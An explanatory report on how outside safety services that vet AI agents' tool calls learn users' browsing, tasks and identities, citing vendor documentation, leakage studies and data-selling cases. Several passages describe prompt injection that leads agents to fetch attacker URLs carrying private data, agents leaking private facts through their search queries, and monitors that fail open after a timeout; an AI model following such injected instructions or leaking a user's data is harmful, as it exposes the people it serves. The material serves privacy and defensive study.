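# Privacy costs of checking AI agents' actions with outside safety services

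## What a safety check on an agent sends to an outside service

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions for a user as well as answering questions. To open a web page or send an email, the model must produce a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as the email's recipient and text. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. Companies now use agents to write code and answer customers' mail, often for hours with nobody watching each step.

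Some tool calls do harm. The model may make a mistake, or it may follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document the agent reads. Many products therefore check a tool call before executing it. The check can run on the user's own machine, but most of the organizations that maintain lists of malicious sites or train classifiers to spot dangerous commands are elsewhere, and the simplest approach is to query them. An external check is a query about a proposed action, sent to a service outside the user's control before the agent acts. The checker is the party that runs the service.

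Automated safety checks can block dangerous actions that users would approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But a request to check an action describes what the agent is doing, and that usually reveals what the user is doing.

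### One action, from proposal to execution

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, has the best-documented version of the process. After a user types a request, the agent selects a tool and fills in the arguments. Before the tool runs, Copilot Studio sends a description of the proposed call to whatever security service the company has connected, and the service returns "allow" or "block". If the answer is "allow", the tool runs and the user doesn't notice the check; otherwise, the agent stops and notifies the user. Microsoft specifies that this happens every time the agent considers using a tool, so a task with ten tool calls produces ten queries. Because the service receives each description before it decides, it also receives descriptions of the calls it blocks.

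Vendors usually add that they encrypt the data in transit. This protects the query from anyone between the agent and the checker, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, but not from the checker itself. The usual protocol is TLS, the one behind the padlock in a web browser, which encrypts data between two endpoints. The checker is one of those endpoints, so it has the key, and it decrypts the query because it has to read the question to answer it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Web Risk*, which describes a commercial service for checking addresses against lists of unsafe sites, states that with the simpler of the service's two interfaces, "the server knows which URLs you look up."

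Three kinds of safety check are now in use, and they differ in how much they reveal to the outside service. A hostname check sends only the name of the website. An address check sends the full web address, including the path and any search terms in it. A whole-action check sends the proposed tool call and the conversation that led to it.

### Checks that send a hostname

Claude Code fetches web pages with a tool named WebFetch. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, WebFetch first sends the hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist it maintains. The rest of the address and the contents of the page stay on the user's machine. WebFetch keeps the result for five minutes, so an agent that reads twenty pages of the same site in that time should produce only one query.

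The service sends back very little. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, an outsider's examination of the software from October 2025, prints a sample reply containing only the hostname and a yes or no on whether the tool may fetch from it. The rules behind the answer are unclear, but the outsider guesses that the service uses a list of malicious domains, perhaps combined with sites that do not want automated visitors. The check is still in place. Anthropic's documentation lists it among the connections its desktop app makes by default, and is recent enough (late 2026) to describe the classifier from the August announcement as the normal mode for new sessions.

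How much a hostname reveals depends on the site. The checker learns little from the hostname of a large code-hosting site beyond the fact that the user is programming, but a fertility clinic's hostname reveals most of what is sensitive about the visit, even without the URL path.

The short query also protects less, because a checker that receives only a hostname cannot tell a good page from a bad one on the same site. Redirects are another problem. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many respectable sites forward visitors to other sites, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. The 2025 version of WebFetch addressed this by not following redirects to a different host. The agent had to make a new tool call, which meant the new host was checked too.

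### Checks that send a full address

Avast sells a feature called AI Agent Protection, which works with the agent programs Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. Avast states on a support page updated on May 28, 2026, that commands, source code, file contents and file paths stay on the user's computer for analysis. However, the feature sends every URL the agent accesses to Avast's reputation service, which checks for malware, phishing and scams. Full URLs allow more specific verdicts. In the demonstration on Gen Digital's *Sage*, the page for the engine that Avast's feature runs on, the software blocks one test file by its complete address.

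Sources differ on whether Sage sends web addresses as plain text or as hashes. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents*, from March 2026, reports that Sage sends hashes of URLs. Avast's later page mentions hashes for software packages and plain URLs for web addresses, so it is safer to assume that Avast receives the addresses themselves. A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, which is always 32 bytes long with SHA-256, the function Google uses for Web Risk. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backward, but a company with a big list of known addresses can compute their fingerprints in advance and see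 which one matches, so hashing protects well-known pages less than it might seem to.

A URL can contain private information about the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* describes a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT knows the user lives in London, so it offers a link to a car-search site with "London" in the path, and anyone who receives that URL learns where the user lives. Attackers plant text that induces an agent to fetch a URL on the attacker's server with private data, such as the user's email address, added to the end. They then read the data in the server's log. If the agent first submits that URL to an outside reputation service, the service gets the private data too, even if it blocks the fetch.

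OpenAI built its own link check to prevent this leak, using an index of public addresses rather than a blocklist. A crawler gathers the index without access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent loads it. If not, the agent either tries a different site or warns the user and lets them decide. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) records that by March 2026 the same mechanism covered navigation in Atlas, the company's browser, and in Deep Research. According to the current help page, some sites ask OpenAI not to catalog them, and ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

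OpenAI describes the index as "independent", which could mislead. The index is independent of users' conversations but apparently not of OpenAI, which does the scanning, according to the help page. This is good for privacy because, as OpenAI describes it, the lookup does not send the address to another company.

### Checks that send the whole action

A checker can't judge an email or a payment from a web address. It needs the tool call itself, and often more than that. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that may read internal price lists but has instructions to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether the agent's email is safe to send, the checker has to know what the user asked for, who the recipient is, what the email contains and where that content came from, all of which the company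 would like to keep private.

Copilot Studio sends nearly everything to the outside service. Microsoft publishes a complete sample request for developers who want to build a checking service, which is useful because the people whose messages end up in such requests rarely see one.

| Field | Content in Microsoft's sample | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| User message | "Send an email to the customer" | The task, in the user's words |
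| Thought | "User wants to notify customer" | The agent's stated reason for using the tool |
| Chat history | Three messages, one second apart; in the last, the user names the customer as John Doe | Who is involved, and when the user was typing |
| Previous tool outputs | The result of a lookup: John Doe's email address | Data from the company's own records |
| Tool definition | "Send email", with the inputs "to" and "bcc" | What the agent is able to do |
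| Input values | The customer's address under "to", a stranger's under "bcc" | What this action would do |
| Agent | Codes for the agent, the company's account and the software environment | Which company and which agent |
| User | The user's code in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts | Which employee |
| Trigger, conversation, plan and step | More codes | Which queries belong to the same task |

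The sample reply blocks the call. It gives a numeric reason code, a sentence explaining that the "bcc" field holds a noncompliant address, and a diagnostic note that repeats the address. The verdict depends only on that address, not on John Doe's name or the chat history. A subtler rule, such as one that checks whether the user wanted somebody else copied in, might have needed them.

If anything, the sample understates what a real request would reveal. Its email tool has no subject line or body. A real tool would have both, and the request would include them because the input values contain everything the agent passes to the tool. Previous tool outputs could be much more sensitive than an email address. If the agent has just opened a contract or a medical record, those outputs include the text of that document. In the "thought" field, the agent states the user's purpose, which an observer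 of hostname checks would have to infer from a series of queries.

Customers cannot choose to send less of this data. Microsoft's technical format makes the agent's reasoning, the chat history and the earlier tool outputs optional fields, but when Microsoft previewed the feature in September 2025, it warned that the data sharing "is not customizable" and advised organizations to turn the feature on only if they were comfortable with what it shares. The announcement's list of shared data also left out the earlier tool outputs and the agent's reasoning, which the documentation includes. Microsoft cautions that an outside provider may process or store the data in another region under its own policies. A customer who objects to the sharing has to disconnect the service.

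At least one checker analyzes only a small part of what it receives. CrowdStrike, a large security company, offers its AIDR product as a checker for Copilot Studio. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* confirms that AIDR receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the agent's reasoning, the earlier tool outputs and the identifiers, but says it analyzes "only the tool name and input parameters." CrowdStrike explains that the prompt has already reached the language model by the time the query arrives. That is a fair reason not to scan the prompt, but it doesn't justify receiving it. AIDR also logs the latest user message and the conversation history, which it doesn't analyze, along with the tool inputs. Customers can limit the logging to metadata. They can also run AIDR without a policy, in which case it records the agent's activity but applies no detection rules.

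Microsoft, not CrowdStrike, decides what goes into the request. Microsoft built one interface for all checkers, so a checker that needs little data receives the same data as one that needs a lot.

### When no answer comes

A check also needs a rule for what happens when the checker gives no answer. The system fails open if it then lets the action proceed, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

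According to Microsoft's guide for developers, if the safety service does not reply within one second, a Copilot Studio agent runs the tool as though the reply were "allow". The guide for administrators describes a setting for timeouts and errors, with "allow" as the default and "block" as the alternative, but later says that an agent with no decision after one second goes ahead. CrowdStrike's documentation confirms that the setting applies, so after one second Copilot Studio does whichever of the two the administrator chose.

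If a checker doesn't respond within one second, Copilot Studio by default lets the agent act anyway. By then it has already sent the checker the conversation, the tool outputs and the employee's identifier, so the company has disclosed this data without getting any protection for that action. One second is also little time for elaborate processing, including most of the cryptography that would let a checker work without reading the data.

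If a company's network blocks the connection to Anthropic, WebFetch requests fail until an administrator either permits the connection or turns the check off. When Avast's software can't reach its reputation service, it keeps running but relies only on its local rules.

### Additional exposure

Additional exposure is what a party learns only because of the check. Ranking these products by query size, with WebFetch exposing the least and Copilot Studio the most, leaves out what the checker already knew. Luo and colleagues use a similar notion, "audit-induced privacy exposure", and explicitly count whatever an auditor obtains through other channels as prior knowledge, not as exposure caused by the audit.

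They also specify what sort of checker they are worried about. A semi-honest checker follows the agreed procedure and returns the verdict it is supposed to return, but tries to learn what it can from the data that passes through its hands. This is a milder opponent than an outright malicious one, which might falsify verdicts or tamper with the protocol. It is a decent description of the realistic worry about a reputable company: the service works as advertised, and the logs are sitting there. (The remedy Luo and colleagues propose is to have the checker score an encrypted version of the action.)

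How much a safety check reveals depends on what the checking company already knows. A company using Copilot Studio can have its agents checked by CrowdStrike or by Microsoft's own security product, Defender, whose role Microsoft (2026) describes. Because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio and already has the conversation on its systems, a request sent to Defender tells it little new, whereas the same request sent to CrowdStrike discloses everything in it to another company.

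That simplifies matters by treating a company as a single party. Luo and colleagues instead define parties by who actually has access to the data, so two services inside one company count as separate if they are isolated from each other. A query from Copilot Studio to Defender may therefore expose the conversation to Microsoft employees who could not have opened it before. The company that already runs the agent would learn the least from checking it, so a customer who wants an outside opinion has to disclose some information to another party.

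Claude Code is a good test case because customers can run it with models from several sources. Ordinarily, Anthropic serves the model, so the model generates the fetch request, including the full address, on Anthropic's own systems. When WebFetch then sends the hostname to Anthropic, it exposes almost nothing new.

When a company reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider handles the conversation, and Anthropic states that it receives no prompts or completions. But the hostname check still goes to Anthropic, whichever provider serves the model. Each check gives Anthropic a hostname and the time the agent wanted the page, which it would not otherwise have. The whole query is therefore additional exposure, whereas the same query adds almost none when Anthropic serves the model directly.

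The name on the invoice doesn't reliably show whether a hostname check gives Anthropic new information. Microsoft Foundry is another company's cloud, but Anthropic operates the Claude models there and processes the conversations, so the check discloses little more. Amazon's customers have two options with similar names. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains that Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS and processes the data outside Amazon's boundary, while with Claude on Amazon Bedrock the data stays with Amazon. Of these two, the hostname check is a new disclosure only on Bedrock.

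On Bedrock, the size of a query is a misleading guide to how much it newly discloses. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic offers on every provider, is a whole-action check in which a classifier reviews tool calls before they run. Anthropic states that in its desktop app, under these third-party arrangements, conversation content goes only to the endpoint the customer has configured. The classifier's queries are far larger than a hostname, but they therefore disclose nothing new, because they go to the party that already has the conversation. The hostname check sends much less, but it sends it to Anthropic, which the customer may have chosen Bedrock to avoid.

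Anthropic discloses this in its documentation, but a customer has to read it closely. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, Claude Code turns off error reports and usage statistics by default but leaves the hostname check on. The general switch for nonessential traffic doesn't turn off the check either, which has a separate setting. Anthropic advises public-sector and highly regulated organizations to use that setting if their Code sessions can fetch web pages. A few paragraphs later on the same page, Anthropic assures customers with medical data that on these two clouds the app "does not send user data, prompts, or completions to Anthropic". If the check is left on, that is true only if the list of websites an agent visits for a user is not user data.

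With the check turned off, WebFetch will try to retrieve any address without consulting the blocklist. Anthropic suggests that customers who do this write their own rules about which domains the agent may visit. These rules run locally and send nothing to Anthropic, but someone at the customer's company has to know which sites are dangerous, and the reason for using an outside service was to get that information.

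## How a series of checks reveals the user's purpose

Intent leakage is disclosure that lets an observer infer what a user is trying to do, even if no single query states it. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) describes a company's agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service, then calls a payment-settlement service and a contract-review service. Someone who sees only those contacts, and not the messages, can guess that the company is putting together a cross-border deal.

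Revealing a user's purpose is different from content leakage, which discloses the words in a prompt or an email, and identity leakage, which discloses who is asking. Preventing one kind of leak often does nothing to prevent the others. Encryption hides the text of a message, but the network still needs an address to deliver it, so Dangol treats hiding the content and hiding the pattern of contacts as independent problems. Similarly, removing the user's name from a query doesn't hide the user's purpose.

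Intent leakage matters most for checks that send only hostnames or addresses, since a whole-action check leaves the checker little to infer.

### Why queries reveal more together than singly

Suppose a checker receives the hostnames of a cancer clinic, a wig shop and an employment law firm from one user in an afternoon. Many people visit each of these sites, for various reasons, but few have a reason to visit all three. The most likely reason is that someone is about to start chemotherapy and is worried about their job.

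This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal something when combined. It can expose facts as well as purposes. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working for a fictional retailer, Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the company's growth in online traffic in 2020, finds the answer in an internal document, and moves on to a question that involves the figure 15%. None of the searches states that traffic grew 15%, but an observer who reads them in order can work it out.

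An agent's browsing is unusually useful for inferring the user's purpose because the agent works through a plan, and most of the pages it opens relate to the task. A person browsing the web gets distracted, checks the news and gives up halfway. The research agents in the next study visited 70 to 140 domains per request, in a short burst.

An agent's task is not especially easy to infer from its traffic, compared with other software. Dangol trained a classifier to recognize the type of task from traffic between agents, with the content hidden, and it was right six times as often as chance. The method worked at least as well on ordinary traffic between the components of large web services, but it failed on sequences of steps that were missing from the training data. Agents' contacts, however, pass through outsiders who can watch them, while traffic inside a web service stays with the company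 that runs it.

### Guessing a prompt from a list of websites

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, August 2025; USENIX Security 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It studies research agents, which answer a question by reading dozens of web pages and writing a report. Some people run these agents on their own computers for privacy. Their internet provider can't read the prompt or the pages, but it can see which domains the agent contacts and in what order, along with the timing and size of the encrypted packets. The paper examines what the provider could learn from this traffic.

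The prompts came from three public collections of search tasks, each with 50 to 60 prompts. An agent called GPT Researcher visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per prompt, depending on the collection. The researchers kept 20 prompts from each collection for testing and had a language model guess each prompt from its trace.

The researchers had GPT-4 reduce the real prompt and the guess to short descriptions of the goal, the type of source and the subject, then score the match from 0 to 1, because they didn't expect to recover the exact words. In the setting that produced the paper's main figures, the guesses averaged 0.77 for function (whether both prompts involve the same kind of task) and 0.735 for domain (whether they need the same kind of source). The score for whether the subjects matched in meaning was lower, at 0.52.

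These numbers are average similarity scores, so 0.77 doesn't mean that the model recovered 77% of the prompts, although the abstract's claim to recover "over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge" is easily read that way. The grader had instructions to "be generous in identifying partial matches." A second grader, also told to be lenient, applied a stricter test by judging whether an agent given the guessed prompt would accomplish essentially the same task. Its average score was 0.415, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means roughly the right topic "with some important drift" and 0.4 or less means a loose connection.

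Zero isn't a realistic floor for the function score, which was still 0.345 when the researchers cut the visible domains to 2%, or one or two sites.

The results also varied a lot with the agent. On the same 20 prompts, function scores were 0.565 for AutoGen and 0.54 for Browser-Use, which both left sparser traces. OpenAI's Deep Research reached 0.68, but on only five prompts. Even GPT Researcher fell to 0.585 on the hardest of the three collections. So an observer of a thorough agent can often tell what kind of task the user has set and roughly what it is about, but the exact request is much harder to recover. The rough topic may still be what someone researching an illness or a lawsuit wanted to keep private.

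### What builds up over several sessions

Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of browsing by invented personas, each with 32 traits such as age, religion and occupation. For each persona, a language model wrote 21 to 35 queries over seven sessions, with instructions to work five of the traits into them. AutoGen then carried out the queries. Another model inferred up to 19 of the 32 traits, with a similarity score above 0.7, from only the domains visited.

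The observer inferred at most 19 traits for any one persona. For most personas it inferred 12 to 14, compared with 6 to 10 when it saw only three sessions. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but always guessing the more common answer would also score well on these without any traffic data, because most Americans have insurance and few are veterans. Political views and income, which are harder to guess this way, scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

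Evidence from real people is limited. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed that an observer can often tell from encrypted traffic which specialized agent someone is using. They then inferred users' occupations from the mix of agents they used. For 49 participants, using their reported preferences, the top three guesses included the right occupational group out of 12 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for three random picks. Accuracy rose with the number of agents in a user's history, which matters for a checker that serves several of a user's agents.

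### Guessing secrets from web searches

A search query usually discloses more than a domain because it contains words. Gurung and colleagues built *MosaicLeaks*, a set of 1,001 research tasks, to measure how much such queries disclose. Most tasks alternate between a company's internal documents and the public web, and the answer to one question supplies a detail needed for the next. The observer, which could be a search provider or a browser extension, sees every web query in order, but not the internal documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers.

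The paper measures three levels of leakage. Intent leakage means the observer can guess the questions the agent is researching. Answer leakage means the observer, given a list of questions about the private documents, can answer at least one. Full-information leakage means the observer can state a true private fact without seeing those questions. The paper's headline figure counts a task as leaking if the observer gets any private fact at least partly right, with or without the questions.

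Across six models, the main figure ranged from 9.7% to 42.9% of tasks. The researchers then tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Private facts leaked (headline) | Intent leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 3.8 |
| Original, with a prompt about privacy | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 3.2 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 7.4 |
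| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 5.1 |

Prompting the model to be careful reduced leakage slightly, mostly because the model searched less. The same prompt cut leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% in Gemma4-31B-IT, a larger model, but did not change it in StepFun-3.5-Flash. Training only for task success increased leakage because the model learned to search more, and each search gave the observer more information.

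The privacy training penalized each batch of queries that leaked information, either alone or combined with earlier batches. The resulting model worded its queries differently, and the share of web queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. The model can't have reduced leakage just by searching less, because it searched more than the original model did. It also solved almost as many tasks as the model trained only for success.

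The paper's main result is that privacy training cut leakage of private facts from 34.0% to 6.5%. Intent leakage fell only from 51.1% to 24.2%, probably because the training penalized disclosing facts but never directly penalized queries that revealed the question. When Claude Opus 4.7 served as both observer and judge on 100 of the test tasks, leakage of private facts fell from 52.0% to 14.3% and intent leakage from 96.3% to 75.7%. By Opus's assessment, the observer could still tell what the agent was researching in about three out of four tasks. These rates may be higher than the original ones because Opus guesses better than the original judge or grades more leniently.

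Gurung and colleagues rank intent leakage as the least serious of their three levels. That ranking is reasonable for a company guarding its sales figures, but less so for a private person, who often wants to keep the question itself secret.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to encourage agents to leak, and discarded candidate questions that an agent could easily research without using the private detail. The internal documents cover only three fictional companies. The observer also sees every query for a single task, which the paper calls a stress test.

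### From purpose to person

Browsing patterns can also help an observer work out whose purpose it is. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, analyzed a month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany. For 95% of them, nobody else in the data had the same four most-visited domains. An observer who tracked only the 100 most popular domains could still tell 82% of the users apart by the five they visited most.

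An anonymity set is the group of people who fit what an observer has seen. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, four domains usually narrow that set to one person out of 2,148. Many more people would share the same four domains in a whole country, and the paper doesn't establish how many. An older and much larger study suggests that people can still be identified in larger groups. *Web Tracking* (2015), a survey of tracking methods, describes research that could single out 42% of 368,284 internet users by testing which of 50 websites they had visited, and 70% with a list of 500.

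A unique pattern identifies somebody only if the observer can match it to a record it already has. Oliveira and colleagues tested such matching by splitting the data into two periods and matching users between them. With ten hours of browsing, they matched 60% of users by their top five domains and 90% by their top 20. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) studied the same kind of tracking over longer periods. According to Jeong and colleagues' summary, it found that fingerprints remain stable across years, even after users reset their cookies.

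All of this is about human habits, which an agent's browsing may not reflect. The sites an agent visits depend on the task and on what the search engine ranks highly, so if two people ask the same question, their agents may leave similar traces. An agent that does a user's routine errands, visiting the same bank, school and pharmacy every week, would presumably reproduce the user's habits, but one that does occasional research might not.

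### Decoys and other ways to blur the pattern

One way to hide the user's purpose is to add false patterns to the series of checks. Jeong and colleagues tested this by having a language model write decoy prompts on related topics, which the agent carried out alongside the real one. For example, a question about Swahili food might run with a decoy about Italian cuisine. One decoy cut the function score from 0.77 to 0.61, and five cut it to 0.565.

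The benefit wasn't very consistent. Three decoys did slightly worse than one on function, and shuffling all the domains together, which was meant to represent a stronger defender, helped the observer. Some of that may be noise, since there were only 20 test prompts. For traits, decoys from a persona unlike the user reduced the median accuracy on occupation by 24.3% but made no difference to behavioral traits. The paper reports that the defense reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average, so the observer could still infer a good deal.

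Decoys also add a lot of computation because each one is a full run of the agent, so a task with five decoys takes six runs. An external checker would have to check every decoy page too. It would have several times as many queries to answer, and some of its warnings would be about pages the user never wanted.

A decoy request may not hide much if it shares the real request's subject. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing a request for advice on HIV medication with a request to write a popular article about HIV, so that an observer might take the user for a medical professional. The paper doesn't test this, and the observer would still know that the subject was HIV.

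Visiting fewer sites costs less. Jeong and colleagues reduced the share of domains available and had a language model rate the resulting reports.

| Share of domains | Function score | Domain score | Rating of the agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 8.32 |
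| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 7.65 |

The agent could apparently have skipped nine in ten of the domains it visited without writing a worse report. But the first 60% of cuts added almost no privacy, so an agent would have to become very selective to hide much more from the observer.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considered a more aggressive observer, which runs a website and learns from the links an agent picks there. On average, it recovered the concepts in users' questions with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines how many guesses are right with how many of the real concepts they cover, and 1 is perfect). Four existing defenses changed the score by less than 0.03 because they look for sensitive text leaving the agent, and there was none. The paper proposes a new defense that separates fetching pages from choosing among them. The agent fetches a fixed budget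 of pages, regardless of what it privately knows about the user, and then chooses from local copies. This lowered the score to 0.39 with no extra calls to a language model.

### How far this applies to a safety checker

These observers were internet providers, search companies, websites and tool providers, not safety checkers. A checker's view differs from theirs in some ways that make the user's purpose easier to infer and others that make it harder.

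A hostname check can cache its answers, as Claude Code's does. In the setting behind the 0.77 score, the agent opened about 146 addresses on 70 domains per prompt, so a cache could remove around half of the queries, but the checker would still receive every domain at least once. Jeong and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding timing information to the domains, so hiding the repeat visits probably protects very little.

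Local filtering should do better. If software on the user's machine can clear familiar sites, only the rest go to the checker. The table above suggests that this remainder has to be small, around 10% of domains, before the scores drop much. It might have to be even smaller, because a local list would clear popular sites and pass on obscure ones, which reveal more about the user. Oliveira and colleagues found that most people could be told apart by their two least-visited domains alone.

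In one respect, the 0.77 score applies better to a hostname checker than to an internet provider. A provider sees connections to the advertising and tracking services that pages load, as well as to the pages themselves. The GPT Researcher traces came from the agent's own log of visited addresses, which leaves out those services, and a hostname checker would receive a similar list. AutoGen's traces came from real network traffic and were noisier, which may partly explain its lower scores.

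The usual protections against an internet provider also don't work against a checker. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had no VPN, a service that hides the sites a user visits from the local network. A VPN would hide the hostnames from the provider, but the checker would still get each one because the agent sends it there to be checked.

Checks that send full addresses disclose more. When the observer in Jeong and colleagues' experiment saw complete URLs, the function score rose only from 0.77 to 0.81, but the stricter grader's average rose from 0.415 to 0.60. With only 60% of the URLs, that average was still 0.59. If an agent searches by opening addresses that contain the search terms, an address checker also receives the queries, much like the observer in *MosaicLeaks*.

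Account identifiers make it much easier to link queries to one user. The trait experiment assumed an observer who could already link a week of sessions to one user, for example by network address. Gurung and colleagues didn't test observers who see queries from several tasks or users mixed together, which would presumably make guessing harder. A checker that receives a user code and a conversation code with each query, as Copilot Studio's does, can separate the queries by user and conversation without relying on browsing habits.

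The closest comparison for whole-action checks is *IntentMiner*, in which Yao and colleagues studied a semi-honest company that runs tools for other people's agents. The company sees each tool's name and description, the arguments and the result, but not the user's prompt. Different language models inferred the user's intent from these records, and other models judged that the inference matched the real request 73% to 86% of the time. The conversations were machine-generated, and few involved sensitive subjects. Some of the inferences also required little more than reading the arguments. In one example, the arguments to a diet-planning tool list the user's high blood pressure, borderline cholesterol and prediabetes.

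Yao and colleagues also tried leaving out the arguments. The share of names and other specifics that the model recovered fell by 18% to 20%, and the guesses became vaguer. The model reconstructed a question about the languages of Brazil as one about "a specific country", although its guess still mentioned Portuguese. Withholding arguments from a safety checker would similarly limit what it could learn, but the checker often needs them to reach a verdict, as with the stranger's address in Microsoft's sample request.

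## Checking services that kept, published or sold what they saw

When a checker has to read a query to answer it, the user's simplest protection is a promise from the checker, such as a promise to delete queries after a set time, to prevent most of its staff from seeing them, or not to sell them. Avast's reputation service, Anthropic's hostname check and the security products that companies connect to Copilot Studio can all read the queries they receive, so their users depend on such promises.

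A checker's privacy promise can fail even if it was sincere. An engineer may leave a log switched on by mistake, or a new owner may want to make money from the data. A technical limit, by contrast, prevents the checker from reading or linking the queries even if it wants to.

Privacy promises can cover retention, which is how long the data exists, or access, which is who can read it in the meantime. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy that is stricter about access than about retention. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept business customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days. By default its staff can't read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The opposite policy would be to delete every query immediately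 but let any engineer read queries as they arrive. That would leave no archive to steal but give customers little protection from curious employees.

Some privacy promises give little detail about the data sent for a safety check. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days for commercial customers, and for five years for consumers who let the company train models on it. Its documentation gives no separate period for the hostnames that WebFetch sends to be checked. A customer on Amazon Bedrock would want to know how long Anthropic keeps those hostnames, because Anthropic would not otherwise learn them.

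### Browsing histories for sale

The best-documented complaint about a checking service's promises concerns Avast, which now checks web addresses for AI agents. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Avast of selling the browsing histories of people who had installed its antivirus software and browser extensions for protection. According to the complaint, Avast had since at least 2014 collected users' searches and the pages they visited, and stored them indefinitely. Its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 buyers between 2014 and 2020.

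Avast told users it would share their data only in aggregate and anonymous form, which the FTC alleged was false. Jumpshot's feeds gave each browser a unique identifier and could include every website visited, with precise times and the user's city. Browsing histories are often unique, so leaving out the user's name doesn't make them anonymous.

Some buyers had permission to combine Jumpshot's data with data brokers' records on individual users. One was Omnicom, an advertising group, whose contract gave it an "All Clicks Feed" covering six countries. The Record reports that Jumpshot charged it about $2 million a year.

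Avast settled for $16.5 million, about eight times that annual fee. The FTC's final order, from June 2024, bans it from selling, disclosing or licensing browsing data for advertising. The order also required Avast to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it, and to notify the affected users. The ban doesn't stop Avast from collecting the web addresses its agent product checks.

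Web of Trust was a browser add-on that offered tools for safe browsing. In 2016, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR posed as a data company and asked a reseller for a sample. According to DW's *German report points to online privacy violations*, they received 10 billion web addresses from roughly 3 million computers in Germany, and a significant amount of the data came from Web of Trust.

The company said it had anonymized the data it sold, but The Register (2016) reported that the journalists identified more than 50 people and found information about police investigations and companies' finances. The add-on then disappeared from several browsers' stores. Web of Trust later made its privacy policy more explicit about selling data, according to *If you use a browser extension, your full Internet history may be*, an article from Private Internet Access, which sells VPNs.

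Both cases concern browsing by people, not agents, but Avast's shows how long a company can sell such data before a regulator acts. The FTC's complaint came four years after the sales ended.

### Private links made public

A checker can also expose data without selling it or breaking a promise. Urlscan.io opens web addresses that people submit and reports whether the pages look malicious. Submitters can make a scan private, but anyone can search public scans.

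In February 2022 GitHub, the code-hosting company, told some users that an automated process had sent their usernames and the names of private repositories to urlscan.io. The Hacker News' *Experts Find URLScan Security Scanner Inadvertently Leaks Sensitive URLs and Data* (2022) reports that this prompted Positive Security, a Berlin firm, to investigate. The firm found public listings of links to shared documents, password-reset pages, team invitations and invoices. Anyone with such a link may be able to open the page.

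These links often became public without anyone deciding to publish them. Sophos explains that many security tools can look up addresses on urlscan.io automatically. One organization found that its own misconfigured security software had made a link to a work contract public, according to Hackread's *Urlscan.io API Inadvertently Leaked Sensitive Data and URLs*.

Positive Security notified urlscan.io in July 2022, and the service released a version with clearer visibility settings that month. It also added rules for deleting results and contacted customers who had submitted many public scans, as The Daily Swig's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services* reports. Fortinet, whose security software can submit addresses to urlscan.io, advised its customers to keep the private option checked.

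Private links still turn up in public scans. In early 2025, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected about 6.1 million web addresses for *The Silent Spill* (2026) from urlscan.io, two other security scanners, a web archive and sites where people paste text. Their software flagged 12,331 potential leaks, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 open sessions for signing contracts. They checked 232 of the flagged links by hand and found 28 false alarms. When they revisited 2,000 flagged links after 75 days, 38% still opened without a login.

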